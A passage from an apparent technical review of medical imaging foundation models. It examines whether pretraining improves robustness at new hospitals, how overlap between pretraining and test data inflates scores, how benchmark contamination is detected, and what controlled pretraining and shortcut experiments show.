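The teams had other advantages. They could submit to the Danish validation set as often as they liked, and they made 322 submissions. The feedback let them choose settings that suited Danish scans without training on those scans. Many teams also averaged several networks or used elaborate fine-tuning. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of pretraining from these choices.

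Picking the best model for each task after the test also exaggerates the benefit, because no single model achieved all three results. The model with the highest AUROC for infarcts had a Dice score of 0.003 for meningiomas, so it almost completely failed to outline them.

FOMO25 did not test models on held-out Indian or Boston cases, so its results can't show whether the pretrained models were more robust than the baselines or just more accurate.

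### Supervision and scale in FOMO25

The best age estimates came from BrainAgeNeXt, a supervised network that FOMO2JOMO used for its Open Track entry. Other researchers had trained the network on 11,574 scans from 33 datasets, labelled with the patients' ages. The entry's average error was 6.8 years, compared with 11.0 for the best self-supervised model. The team found that fine-tuning on the Boston cases didn't help, so it kept the original weights and only subtracted a constant from the predictions.

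This comparison is unfair to self-supervision because BrainAgeNeXt had been trained on more than 50 times as many age labels as the competition supplied. But it does show that labels from many sites can produce a model that works at a new site. The benefit was specific to age, as the same team's BrainAgeNeXt entries had an AUROC of only 0.625 for infarcts and a Dice score of 0.039 for meningiomas.

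Larger models and longer pretraining did not reliably improve performance. FOMO2JOMO's winning Method Track model had 18.9 million parameters and needed a single graphics processor, whereas a model with 500 million parameters came eighth of ten. Curia, pretrained on an estimated million or more CT and MRI scans, came sixth of nine in the Open Track. But its team kept the encoder frozen and analysed each scan slice by slice, so pretraining dataset size wasn't the only difference.

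The team DKFZ_MIC entered both tracks with the same network, pretrained by masked autoencoding on FOMO60K for one and on OpenMind, a larger collection of 114,570 scans, for the other. It kept the length of pretraining and the fine-tuning procedures the same. With OpenMind, its Dice score for meningiomas rose from 0.171 to 0.252, but its AUROC for infarcts stayed at 0.569 and its average error in estimating age rose slightly, from 13.3 to 13.7 years. OpenMind may differ from FOMO60K in more than size, so the improvement on meningiomas may not be due to size alone.

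### Seven transfers without retraining

*nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test from a much larger project. The researchers pretrained a convolutional network and a transformer by masked autoencoding on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. Before pretraining, they removed exact copies of scans in their test datasets.

They then fine-tuned each network to outline organs or tumours on one dataset and tested it on another without retraining. The seven transfers included testing a heart MRI model on scans from a different group of centres and applying a brain tumour model to patients in Africa. The table gives average Dice scores for the pretrained convolutional network, the same network trained from random weights, and several other models. nnU-Net is a widely used supervised method that adapts its design to each dataset. The last four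 models are earlier foundation models.

| Network | Internal Dice | External Dice |
|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, convolutional | 0.849 | 0.749 |
| Same network, random starting weights | 0.824 | 0.704 |
| nnU-Net | 0.827 | 0.700 |
| Merlin | 0.829 | 0.705 |
| CT-FM | 0.821 | 0.682 |
| Curia | 0.737 | 0.627 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.772 | 0.549 |

Pretraining raised the external score by 4.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.4) and the internal score by 2.5 points. On the logit scale, a line through the two networks trained from random weights, one convolutional and one transformer, predicts an external score of about 0.737 at nnFoundation's internal score. nnFoundation scored 0.749, which would be about one point of effective robustness, so higher accuracy explains most of the gain. This estimate is crude because it uses only two baselines.

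Harsy and colleagues measured each network's robustness as the share of its internal score that it kept on external data. Pretraining raised this share by 2.8 percentage points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 5.6, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The gain also varied between tasks. Pretraining raised the external score by 11 points for vertebrae on CT, from 0.660 to 0.772, but by only one point for the pancreas on MRI. The short fine-tuning schedule may also have favoured pretraining. All the networks in these tests trained for 150 passes instead of the usual 1,000, and a network that starts from random weights generally needs longer to learn a task.

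The results for earlier foundation models are a reason not to generalise from nnFoundation. Harsy and colleagues tested seven of these models. Six had lower external scores than the convolutional network trained from random weights, and Merlin matched it. The models have different architectures, so the results don't isolate the effect of pretraining, but using a foundation model didn't guarantee better performance on external data.

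### Local training at partner sites

Harsy and colleagues also sent nnFoundation to partner institutions, which ran their own evaluations on 28 datasets that the core team never saw. This guards against some choices the developers might have made in their own favour. However, the partners were co-authors, and 21 of the 28 datasets came from one company, Siemens.

Each partner fine-tuned the convolutional network on its own labelled scans and compared it with the same network trained from random weights.

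| Share of local training data | Random weights, Dice | nnFoundation, Dice | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.042 (0.019 to 0.069) |
| 20% | 0.707 | 0.725 | 0.019 (0.003 to 0.038) |
| 50% | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.009 (−0.005 to 0.023) |
| 100% | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.011 (0.001 to 0.025) |

The gain from pretraining shrank as the number of local labels increased, as it did for RETFound on retinal images. For outlining spine lesions on MRI, however, the network trained from random weights scored higher than the pretrained one at every data size, with a Dice score of 0.179 against 0.149 when both used all the data.

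Each network in these tests was trained and tested on scans from the same partner, so the results measure data efficiency, as REMEDIS's did after local retraining. They don't measure robustness at a site that had supplied no labels, although Harsy and colleagues call the tests external validation because outsiders ran them on private data. To test robustness, one partner would have to run its fine-tuned network on another partner's scans of the same organ, without retraining, and compare it with a network that started from random weights.

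## When external test data were part of the pretraining

The images in an external test set may have been in the pretraining data, because developers collect as many public images as they can and often test on public datasets. A good score on such a test set doesn't show how well the model would work at a hospital whose images were in neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data.

Independent tests are scarce, even without excluding those whose test data were part of the pretraining. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) covers 705 studies and confirms independent external validation in only 173.

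### Levels of overlap

| Overlap | What it can inflate |
|---|---|
| The same image with its label or report | Accuracy on that image, because the model can recall the answer |
| The same image without its label | The apparent ability to handle unfamiliar scanners and patients |
| Another image of the same patient | Accuracy on that patient, especially if the other image had a label |
| Other patients from the same hospital | The performance to expect at hospitals outside the pretraining data |
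| No shared images, but developers chose the model by its score on the benchmark | The chosen model's score, because selection favours lucky results |

Overlap between training and test data can lower a test score as well as raise it. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) found 789 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that also appear in its training set, only 11 of them with the same label in both. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified all 11 correctly. It was right on only 29% of the other 778, compared with 80% of the whole validation set. Some of those 778 photographs may be ambiguous, but the network had probably also learned their training labels, which differed from the validation labels.

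Radiology reports used in pretraining can reveal the test answers in the same way. Pérez-García and colleagues left MRM out of their report-writing comparison because its developers had trained it on every image and report in MIMIC-CXR, including the test cases.

Patient overlap between training and test data is easy to miss when a dataset lacks patient identifiers. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) reports that 20 of the 78 test images in a public breast ultrasound dataset nearly duplicate a training or validation image, probably because they show the same patient. A network can do well on these images by recognising a lesion it has already seen.

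An encoder pretrained on the test hospital's images without labels can't recall their diagnoses, but it may already have adapted to that hospital's scanners and patients. In Miller and colleagues' model, unlabelled images from the new hospital can give a classifier the information it needs to rise above the baseline trend. With enough of these images, the direction in which they vary most can reveal the line between the diseased and healthy clusters, even without labels to identify which cluster is which.

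Repeated use of a benchmark inflates scores even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose developers compare ten equally good models on a test set, and each score has a standard error of 2 AUROC points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring model will score about 3 points above its true performance on average. Models tested on the same patients tend to make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller.

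### Named models and named test sets

| Model | Test set | Known overlap with training data |
|---|---|---|
| RETFound | Kaggle EyePACS | Same images, without labels |
| RETFound | APTOS-2019, IDRID, MESSIDOR-2, UK Biobank | None listed by the developers |
| RETFound-Green, DERETFound | ODIR, DDR | Same datasets, without labels |
| RAD-DINO | RSNA-Pneumonia | Same images, without labels, unless the developers removed them |
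| CheXagent | Public chest X-ray datasets | Varies, because training drew on about 28 public datasets |
| MaMA, GLAM | RSNA mammography, site 1 | Same hospital system, possibly the same patients |
| DinoBloom (blood cells) | Matek, MLL23, Raabin | Same datasets, without labels |
| TorchXRayVision DenseNet | ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest | Same datasets, with labels |

About 88,600 of RETFound's pretraining images came from EyePACS. That is almost exactly the size of the whole Kaggle release, so the pretraining probably included that dataset's test images as well as its training images. The other images came from Moorfields, so this overlap doesn't affect RETFound's external scores on the other retinopathy datasets or in UK Biobank.

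Models in the same comparison can differ in which test datasets overlap with their training data. In *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Bragança, Caliari and colleagues (2026) trained a retinopathy network on labelled images from EyePACS and DDR, and report that it outperformed RETFound, RETFound-Green and MedGemma on every dataset. RETFound's training data also included EyePACS images, and RETFound-Green's included DDR images. The scores on IDRID, APTOS-2019 and MESSIDOR-2 are therefore more informative. The new network's agreement with the reference grades (quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.835, 0.865 and 0.720 on these datasets, compared with 0.920 on EyePACS.

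In *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model*, Engelmann and Bernabeu (2024) pretrained RETFound-Green, a smaller retinal model, on 75,000 public images. All of these were among the 150,786 real images used for DERETFound, so any test set that overlaps RETFound-Green's pretraining data also overlaps DERETFound's.

Engelmann and Bernabeu expected the original RETFound to do best on retinopathy tests, because it was pretrained on the most images related to diabetic retinopathy. On IDRID, however, RETFound-Green had four significant wins, DERETFound two and RETFound one. RETFound-Green also did best on photographs of infants from China with retinopathy of prematurity, a disease absent from all three models' pretraining data. The number of wins may be misleading, because Engelmann and Bernabeu tested significance across 100 resamples of the same test images, which can make a tiny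 difference look significant. Even so, the results don't suggest that more exposure to a disease produced better features for it.

RAD-DINO's results on RSNA-Pneumonia don't show an obvious benefit from overlap either. The ChestX-ray14 data used in its pretraining may still have included the RSNA images. Its AUROC was 0.884, slightly below the 0.890 of MRM, which was trained only on Boston data. However, pneumonia is common in public datasets, so MRM may have had enough examples to perform well without overlap.

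CheXagent is harder to assess because it was trained on so many public sources. Anyone who tests it on a public chest X-ray dataset has to check whether that dataset was one of them. Shin and colleagues reported stable results for CXR-Foundation and MedImageInsight across the Boston and NIH data, but they didn't address whether either model's pretraining had included those data. They also trained separate classifiers on each dataset, so they didn't measure transfer between the two.

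Mammography datasets with different names can come from the same hospital. Emory University in Atlanta supplied both EMBED and site 1, the American part of the RSNA mammography set. MaMA and GLAM were both pretrained on EMBED, so site 1 is not a new hospital for them, even if the two datasets share no images.

Overlap can be more serious for supervised networks, because they also learn from the labels. The DenseNet in the multinational chest X-ray benchmark comes from TorchXRayVision, an open-source library. The library's developers trained the network on labelled images from the four collections in the table and several others, which together make up most of the public data that researchers use to test it. A fair comparison with a foundation model needs a test set that neither model has seen.

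### How much exposure raises a score

Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on ImageNet. They found near-identical copies of 2,281 of the 50,000 validation photographs in LAION, OpenCLIP's training data. OpenCLIP classified 67.65% of these photographs correctly, but removing them from the validation set lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.64 points, from 54.18% to 53.54%.

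The overall effect is small because few test images had copies in the training data. If a share p of the test images overlaps and the model scores g points higher on those images than on the rest, the overlap adds p × g points to the total. Here that is 0.046 × 14.1, or about 0.64 points. In medical imaging, p can be close to 1 because developers often add an entire public dataset to their pretraining data. Even a small g would then raise the overall external score.

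The 14-point gap is probably not all due to exposure. Photographs with many copies on the web may show their subjects unusually clearly, which would make them easier for any model. LAION's captions may also name the object, in which case OpenCLIP's pretraining effectively included labels.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, froze 15 encoders and trained linear probes to recognise five types of white blood cell in one dataset, Acevedo. They then tested the probes on three datasets made with other equipment. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three test sets but not Acevedo. The overlap with one test set, MLL23, was hard to see because DinoBloom's developers had listed it only as data from an anonymous laboratory. Sharma and Tapadiva identified it partly from its size, 41,906 images.

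DinoBloom builds on DINOv2, so comparing the two at the same model size roughly shows the effect of the additional pretraining. The scores are F1 averaged over the five cell types.

| Model size | Matek, DINOv2 → DinoBloom | MLL23, DINOv2 → DinoBloom | Raabin, DINOv2 → DinoBloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.505 → 0.613 | 0.634 → 0.671 | 0.248 → 0.341 |
| Base | 0.595 → 0.635 | 0.650 → 0.553 | 0.444 → 0.448 |
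| Large | 0.555 → 0.648 | 0.588 → 0.552 | 0.315 → 0.385 |

On average, DinoBloom scored 8 points higher on Matek and 6 points higher on Raabin, but 3 points lower on MLL23. The gains can't be credited to exposure to the test images alone, because DinoBloom also learned about blood cells in general. The lower score on MLL23 shows that pretraining on a test set's images doesn't guarantee a better result. Image size may have contributed to that lower score, since Sharma and Tapadiva ran every encoder on images 224 pixels wide, whereas DinoBloom's default is 518. At 518 pixels, the large DinoBloom moved up from tenth on MLL23 to the middle of the ranking.

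Effective robustness can't show whether DinoBloom's scores are inflated. All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on Acevedo, so their internal scores are too similar to fit a useful line. Sharma and Tapadiva conclude that their data neither demonstrate nor rule out inflation.

They also ran a controlled experiment with the small DINOv2, which had no dedicated blood-cell pretraining. They fine-tuned it on labelled cells from one of the three test sets, trained a new probe on Acevedo, and tested the result on all three. Each test set's score rose more when the encoder had been fine-tuned on that set than on another, by an average of 12.8 points for Matek, 12.1 for MLL23 and 5.9 for Raabin.

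This experiment used labels, so it probably overstates how much exposure to unlabelled images would help. It is also unclear from the description whether the fine-tuning images were among the test images. If they were, the gains would include memorised answers. A direct test would pretrain two copies of the same encoder on the same number of images, one with unlabelled images from the test hospital and one without, then fine-tune both on another hospital's labels and compare their scores at the test hospital.

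### An audit of medical vision-language benchmarks

When developers don't publish their training data, outsiders have to look for indirect signs of overlap with the test data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tried four ways of doing this on four open models, including CheXagent and Qwen2.5-VL, and three benchmarks of questions about medical images: SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD.

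The near-neighbour test compares each benchmark image with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles and a common source of training images. An encoder turns all the images into features, and the test flags a benchmark image if its closest figure lies within a set distance. Xu, Wu and Ryu chose that distance by measuring how far 5,000 of the figures were from their nearest neighbours and taking the 1st percentile.

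The test flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images with one encoder and 4.2% with a larger one, or only 19 and 4 distinct images. On VQA-RAD, whose images come from a different source, it flagged 4.9% and 0.9% with the same encoders, so SLAKE's rates were four to five times as high.

Xu, Wu and Ryu inspected all 20 flagged SLAKE images and confirmed no duplicates. One case was ambiguous, and the other matches showed the same view of different patients. The flagged pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.98, the level at which Ramos and colleagues counted two photographs as identical. The two studies used different encoders, but the result suggests that a threshold suited to everyday photographs can be far too loose for chest X-rays, which look much alike.

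The similar images didn't clearly help the models either. Xu, Wu and Ryu compared the probability each model gave to correct answers for flagged and unflagged images. Two of the four models did slightly better on the flagged images and two did worse.

The ordering test looks for exposure to the benchmark's text. A model trained on a benchmark file may have met the questions in their published order. Xu, Wu and Ryu therefore calculated an order-dependent score from the model's answer probabilities, and compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. If N random orders score at least as high as the published order, then

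p = (1 + N) / 10,001.

A small p-value suggests that the model was exposed to the benchmark, but it can also arise if the benchmark groups similar questions together. This is a serious concern because Xu, Wu and Ryu could draw new random orders from one saved score per question, without running the model again. So the test seems to detect whether a model's scores vary with position in the file, rather than whether the model predicts which question follows another.

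The main safeguard is a comparison with BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on medical questions. On PathVQA, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002 and BLIP-2 had 0.0016, so the order of the file probably explains both results. On SLAKE, Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005 and BLIP-2 had 0.31, which is better evidence of exposure. On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all four models and MedGemma had p-values below 0.003, while BLIP-2 had 1.0. That copy contains only a training split, so it would be unsurprising if developers had trained on it.

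The other two detectors failed this control. Both use the probability a model assigns to the least expected words of an answer. One compares the model with the median of the others, and the other checks whether the same 25 questions are unusually easy for two models. On SLAKE, both seemed to show that CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had trained on the same data. But BLIP-2 triggered the median test about as often as they did, and its 25 easiest questions were the same as theirs. The median was low because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the fourth model, had low scores across the whole benchmark, which made every other model look suspicious.

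### Checking whether a test set is external

No single detector can establish that a test set is external, so a check should start with the datasets' documentation and then use image searches to find overlap that isn't documented.

1. List the training data for every part of the system, including its starting weights. *PRIMA* (2026) does this for an image encoder and a text encoder, and finds none of its test datasets in their published training data. It also uses the language model Qwen3, whose training data are undisclosed, but explains that Qwen3 never receives the test images or patient records.
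2. Trace each dataset to its hospitals and dates of collection. Names aren't enough, as MLL23 and RSNA-Pneumonia show. Test sets can also overlap with each other. In colonoscopy, 55 of the 60 images in CVC-300 also appear in CVC-ColonDB, so a pooled result counts them twice.
3. Compare patient identifiers where they exist, and report how many images lack them. In one COVID-19 X-ray dataset checked by *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, no test patient appeared in the training data, but 2,354 training images had no identifier.
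4. Search for near-duplicates, run the same search on a control dataset known to be new, and inspect the matches by eye. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence. With Ramos and colleagues' looser threshold, their detector found every exact copy but only 16% of copies altered by cropping, rotation and similar changes.
5. Recalculate the score without the overlapping cases, for the baselines as well as the foundation model. If the whole dataset was in the pretraining data, this is impossible and the model needs a different test set.
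6. State separately whether the labels, images, patients and hospital are new, and whether anyone used the test set to choose the model. Images taken after the pretraining data were collected are certain to be new, but they may still show the same patients on the same scanners.

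## Experiments that change only the pretraining

To isolate the effect of pretraining, some researchers have pretrained copies of one network on different images, then adapted every copy with the same labels and settings. Comparing two published foundation models rarely isolates this effect, because they usually differ in other ways. If the copies' results differ by more than they do between repeated runs, the pretraining is the likely cause. The researchers also know which images each copy has seen, so they don't have to search for hidden overlap with the test images.

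These experiments support conclusions only about the kinds of pretraining they compare. Comparing two encoders pretrained on data from different countries can show whether the country matters, but not whether either encoder is better than one without medical pretraining.

### London and Shanghai

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, pretrained one model on 904,170 retinal photographs from Moorfields and another on the same number from the Shanghai Diabetes Prevention Program, a community study. Both models used the same large vision transformer and the same settings. The team, which includes several of RETFound's developers, ran the experiment with each of two pretraining methods, masked autoencoding and DINOv2's self-distillation.

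The two collections differ in almost everything except size.

| | Moorfields | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 45.9% White, 18.7% Asian, 9.2% Black, the rest mixed, other or unreported | All Chinese |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.71% | 1.4% |
| Macular oedema | 3.02% | 0.08% |
| Ischaemic stroke | 1.57% | 0.66% |

Zhou and colleagues kept some patients from each site out of pretraining and used them for three tasks: grading diabetic retinopathy, grading macular oedema and predicting an ischaemic stroke within three years. They also used six public datasets of eye disease, including APTOS-2019, IDRID and MESSIDOR-2. They adapted each model to every task by full fine-tuning and by linear probe. The table shows the number of comparisons in which one model had a significantly higher AUROC.

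| Test data | Moorfields model better | Shanghai model better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Shanghai patients | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Held-out Moorfields patients | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Six public datasets | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The country of the pretraining data mattered little for eye disease. All three differences on Moorfields patients were in predicting stroke, which depends on subtle changes in the blood vessels rather than obvious lesions. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend local pretraining for such tasks where it is available. But local pretraining gave no significant advantage on Shanghai's stroke cases, so the evidence for this recommendation comes from one hospital. The pretraining method had a more consistent effect, since the DINOv2 versions did better than the masked autoencoders at both sites.

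Where Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference, the models may still have differed in performance. The team trained each version five times and corrected for 24 comparisons, so two averages had to differ by nearly three times the standard deviation between runs to count as significant. If that standard deviation were 1 AUROC point, a real difference of 2 points would usually go undetected. The test sets were also fairly small. In Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2021), a standard form completed for the preprint, the team reported allotting 30% of the images to testing, which would be about 600 for each Shanghai task.

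The preprint, Zhou (2025), *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models*, emphasized the differences more than the published version did. According to its abstract, the models did significantly better on data that matched their pretraining in about a third of tasks. In the published version, the matching model did better in 3 of the 24 comparisons on held-out patients. The two versions may use different statistics or count tasks differently.

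To explain the mixed results on public data, Zhou and colleagues measured how far each dataset lay from the two pretraining collections. They used the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD²(P, Q) = ‖ E[φ(x)] − E[φ(y)] ‖²,

where x and y are the features of images from datasets P and Q, and φ is a nonlinear transformation. With features from the masked autoencoders, MESSIDOR-2 lay closer to Shanghai, and the Shanghai model did better on it. With DINOv2 features it lay closer to Moorfields, and the Moorfields model did better. The same French photographs can therefore resemble either collection, depending on the encoder. The pattern failed on another public dataset, so this distance isn't a reliable guide to choosing a model.

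### What the parallel models leave open

Each model was trained on labelled images from the same site or dataset as its test cases, as RAD-DINO's probes were. The study therefore doesn't measure performance at a hospital with no labelled images, which would require, for example, training a classifier on London labels and testing it in Shanghai. Comparing scores between the sites wouldn't measure this either, because Moorfields' retinopathy labels came from clinical records, whereas two ophthalmologists graded the Shanghai images.

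Zhou and colleagues also didn't train an equally tuned model without retinal pretraining for comparison, though they say that conventional models typically do worse at external sites even after fine-tuning. Suppose both retinal models scored 0.85. If a comparison model scored 0.75, pretraining on retinal images from either country would have added 0.10. If it also scored 0.85, the London and Shanghai models would be equal because neither had gained anything from its retinal images.

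The second possibility is plausible for eye disease. Restrepo and colleagues found that general encoders did much better than retinal ones with linear probes. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model …?* (2025) found that DINOv2 did better than RETFound on eye disease but worse on systemic disease. Stroke, a systemic disease, was the only task on held-out patients for which the source of the retinal pretraining images mattered. Retinal pretraining may contribute more for systemic disease, so the source of its images could make more difference.

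### Age, sex and ethnicity

Zhou and colleagues compared the models within patient groups on a larger set of 10,014 Moorfields images. Only the age groups showed a consistent pattern. People under 40 made up 27.9% of the Shanghai pretraining data and 1.5% of the Moorfields data, while people over 70 made up 3.6% and 51.8%, respectively. With linear probes for retinopathy, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 7.3 points higher than the Moorfields model's in people under 40 and 4.7 points lower in people over 70. The models performed similarly in the middle age group.

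By contrast, the gaps between the models didn't follow the sex or ethnic make-up of their pretraining data, although some were large. For example, the Shanghai model, pretrained only on Chinese participants, scored 11.1 points higher than the Moorfields model in detecting macular oedema in White patients. The abstract's phrase "minimal impact" for sex and ethnicity therefore refers to the lack of a pattern, not the size of the gaps.

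Age may still not be the cause, because the Shanghai images also come from different cameras and healthier patients. Zhou and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age by replacing a third of the Moorfields images with 300,000 synthetic photographs of people under 40. Pretraining on this mixture significantly improved retinopathy detection in young patients, with both fine-tuning (p = 0.02) and a linear probe (p = 0.033), and left overall performance about the same.

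But the image generator had been trained on 200,000 photographs of young people in Shanghai, so its images may also have reflected Shanghai's cameras and population. Adding real photographs of young Moorfields patients would better test the effect of age alone.

### Fewer images, similar results

The parallel models used equal numbers of photographs, so they don't show whether 904,170 were necessary. RETFound-Green suggests they weren't. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2025) pretrained it on 75,000 images at an estimated cost of under $100, compared with about $10,000 for RETFound. The method, Token Reconstruction, trains the network to reconstruct abstract features of an image instead of its pixels.

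They compared the encoders with linear probes. For the external comparison, they trained the probes to detect and grade retinopathy on data from India (IDRID), Brazil (BRSET) or France (MESSIDOR-2), then tested them on the other two datasets. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this one includes a shift between the labelled training data and the test data. The last two columns count statistically significant wins.

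| Model | Real images | Network and image width | Wins within datasets | Wins across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 904,170 | Large, 224 pixels | 7 | 6 |
| DERETFound | 150,786 | Large, 224 pixels | 11 | 17 |
| RETFound-Green | 75,000 | Small, 392 pixels | 36 | 41 |

RETFound-Green had about two-thirds of the wins in tests within datasets and nearly the same share in tests across datasets. This looks more like higher accuracy in general than a smaller drop in accuracy at new sites, although the two sets of tasks differ and a count of wins doesn't measure the size of a drop.

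The count also overstates the independent evidence, because Engelmann and Bernabeu included BRSET twice, once with all its patients and once with only those who have diabetes. In their preprint (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2024), where the transfers covered only India and Brazil, they reported 10 wins each for RETFound-Green and DERETFound and 3 for RETFound.

The models also differed in starting weights (DINOv2 for RETFound-Green, a masked autoencoder for RETFound), pretraining task, network size and resolution. Resolution can't fully explain RETFound-Green's advantage, because a version trained at 224 pixels still had the most wins. RETFound-Green also generally outperformed the original DINOv2 at both resolutions, so the 75,000 retinal images, or the method that used them, improved the general model.

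DERETFound is a closer match for RETFound, with the same architecture, starting weights and pretraining method. It used one-sixth as many real photographs and still had more wins across datasets. However, its developers also pretrained it on more than a million synthetic images, so it didn't receive less training overall. These comparisons show that a model can match RETFound with far fewer real photographs. More photographs might still improve RETFound-Green, but Engelmann and Bernabeu lacked the resources to test this.

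Experiments that directly vary the amount of pretraining data find benefits. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) compared versions of its model pretrained on 10%, 30% and 100% of the same collection, and larger shares gave better results. On one smaller dataset, CQ500, performance hardly changed between 10% and 30% but rose sharply with the full collection.

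*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) continued the pretraining of RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from one institution, with computation held constant. For some tasks, 30,000 local X-rays were enough to outperform publicly available foundation models. This is good evidence that a hospital benefits from pretraining on its own images, but not that the resulting encoder will work better elsewhere. The mammography encoder DINOv3-EMBED became less accurate on external data in two of three tasks after further pretraining on a single collection.

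### Planted shortcuts

A hospital's images differ from another's in many ways at once, so even a controlled comparison of pretraining may not show which cue misled a classifier. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, avoided this problem by planting the cue themselves. They compared convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet with the same architectures pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They then fine-tuned both on small sets of chest X-rays or CT slices in which one of four confounders went with the disease:

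- a small text tag in the upper left of the image;
- denoising, which slightly smooths the image;
- Poisson noise, the graininess of a low-dose scan;
- the patient's recorded gender, with women overrepresented among the cases.

The tag and the two imaging effects, denoising and noise, were applied to lung mass images. Both effects were too faint to see. For atelectasis, the confounder was gender.

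Juodelyte and colleagues varied the share of diseased training images that contained the confounder from 0 to 100%. They tested each network on images with the same association and on images with it reversed, where the confounder appeared in the healthy cases. On the reversed images, a network that relies on the confounder will rank healthy patients as more likely to be diseased than sick ones, and its AUROC will fall below 0.5.

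ImageNet and RadImageNet pretraining gave similar scores on the ordinary test but very different ones on the reversed test. As the association with denoising in the CT training data grew stronger, the reversed AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet networks and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet networks. With the tag, ImageNet networks fell from 0.84 to 0.02, meaning they gave the healthy image the higher score in 98% of pairs. RadImageNet networks fell to 0.22, still far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

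The difference was smaller for gender, the most realistic confounder. RadImageNet networks had an average advantage of 12 points when at least 10% of the diseased training images carried the confounder. With Poisson noise in X-rays, both kinds of network relied on the shortcut about equally. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that RadImageNet hadn't prepared the networks for this kind of noise because it contains no X-rays.

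The networks scored similarly on the ordinary tests but differently on the reversed ones, which is good evidence that pretraining affects robustness separately from accuracy. However, pretraining was supervised on both collections, so the experiment compares medical images with everyday photographs but does not test self-supervised pretraining. The X-ray test for lung masses had only 83 images. Completely reversing a shortcut is also harsher than most changes of hospital, which more often weaken or remove it.

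On the X-rays, networks with random starting weights seemed robust only because they classified every patient as healthy. On the CT data, where half the cases were diseased, their performance fell about as much as that of the ImageNet networks. ImageNet pretraining therefore gave no clear protection against these shortcuts.

Juodelyte and colleagues suspect that networks learn to detect letters from ImageNet, for example from images of computer keyboards, and can then easily use a text tag as a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) supports the more general idea that a network relies more on cues its starting weights already capture. It trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats when the animal's colour also predicted the answer. The network relied mainly on colour when it started from random weights, but more on the animal itself when it started from ImageNet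 weights. ImageNet includes labelled dogs and cats, so the network had already learned the correct distinction during pretraining. Pretraining on a general medical collection may teach a network to distinguish common diseases but not rare ones.

Follow-up work in medical imaging has focused on removing shortcuts during training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also reverses a confounder in chest X-rays, but it compares training methods and does not vary the pretraining. Repeating the test with RadImageNet, RAD-DINO and DINOv2 weights in matched architectures would show whether self-supervised models have the same advantage.

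### Stress tests with and without ImageNet

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on Stanford X-rays, starting each from either ImageNet weights or random weights and keeping all other settings the same. They tested the networks on Stanford X-rays and on MIMIC-CXR. To imitate changes in image acquisition, they blurred the test images or altered their brightness, contrast, sharpness or gamma (the brightness of the midtones).

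On the unaltered X-rays, pretraining changed AUROC by no more than 2 points in any patient group, at Stanford or on MIMIC-CXR. Pretraining made a larger difference on the altered images. At a fixed threshold, the transformer's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed fairly stable when it started from ImageNet weights, but varied much more when it started from random ones. AUROC was mostly stable for all the networks.

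ImageNet pretraining thus seems to have helped the transformer keep its scores on the same scale when the images changed, which matters for a hospital that adopts a ready-made threshold. Undertraining probably doesn't explain the difference, since the transformer with random starting weights had nearly the same AUROC as the pretrained one on unaltered images. DenseNet was less stable than the transformer even with ImageNet weights, but training on images with altered brightness, contrast and gamma made it more robust to those changes. A developer may therefore get part of the benefit without new pretraining.

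The skin lesion results are less clear. Pretraining raised the transformer's AUROC by 2 to 5 points across age and sex groups but gave DenseNet no consistent gain. Performance also varied considerably between the five sites, but all five had supplied training images, so these differences don't measure performance at a new clinic.

Other comparisons with random weights mainly measure accuracy. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* found that pretrained networks were 5 to 18 points more accurate on four retinal tasks, and that networks trained from scratch varied two to four times as much in their scores. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that starting self-supervised training from ImageNet weights raised average accuracy on blood cell images from about 80% to 88%. That average combines results within and across datasets, so the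 gain could come from either.

### A larger test of diversity

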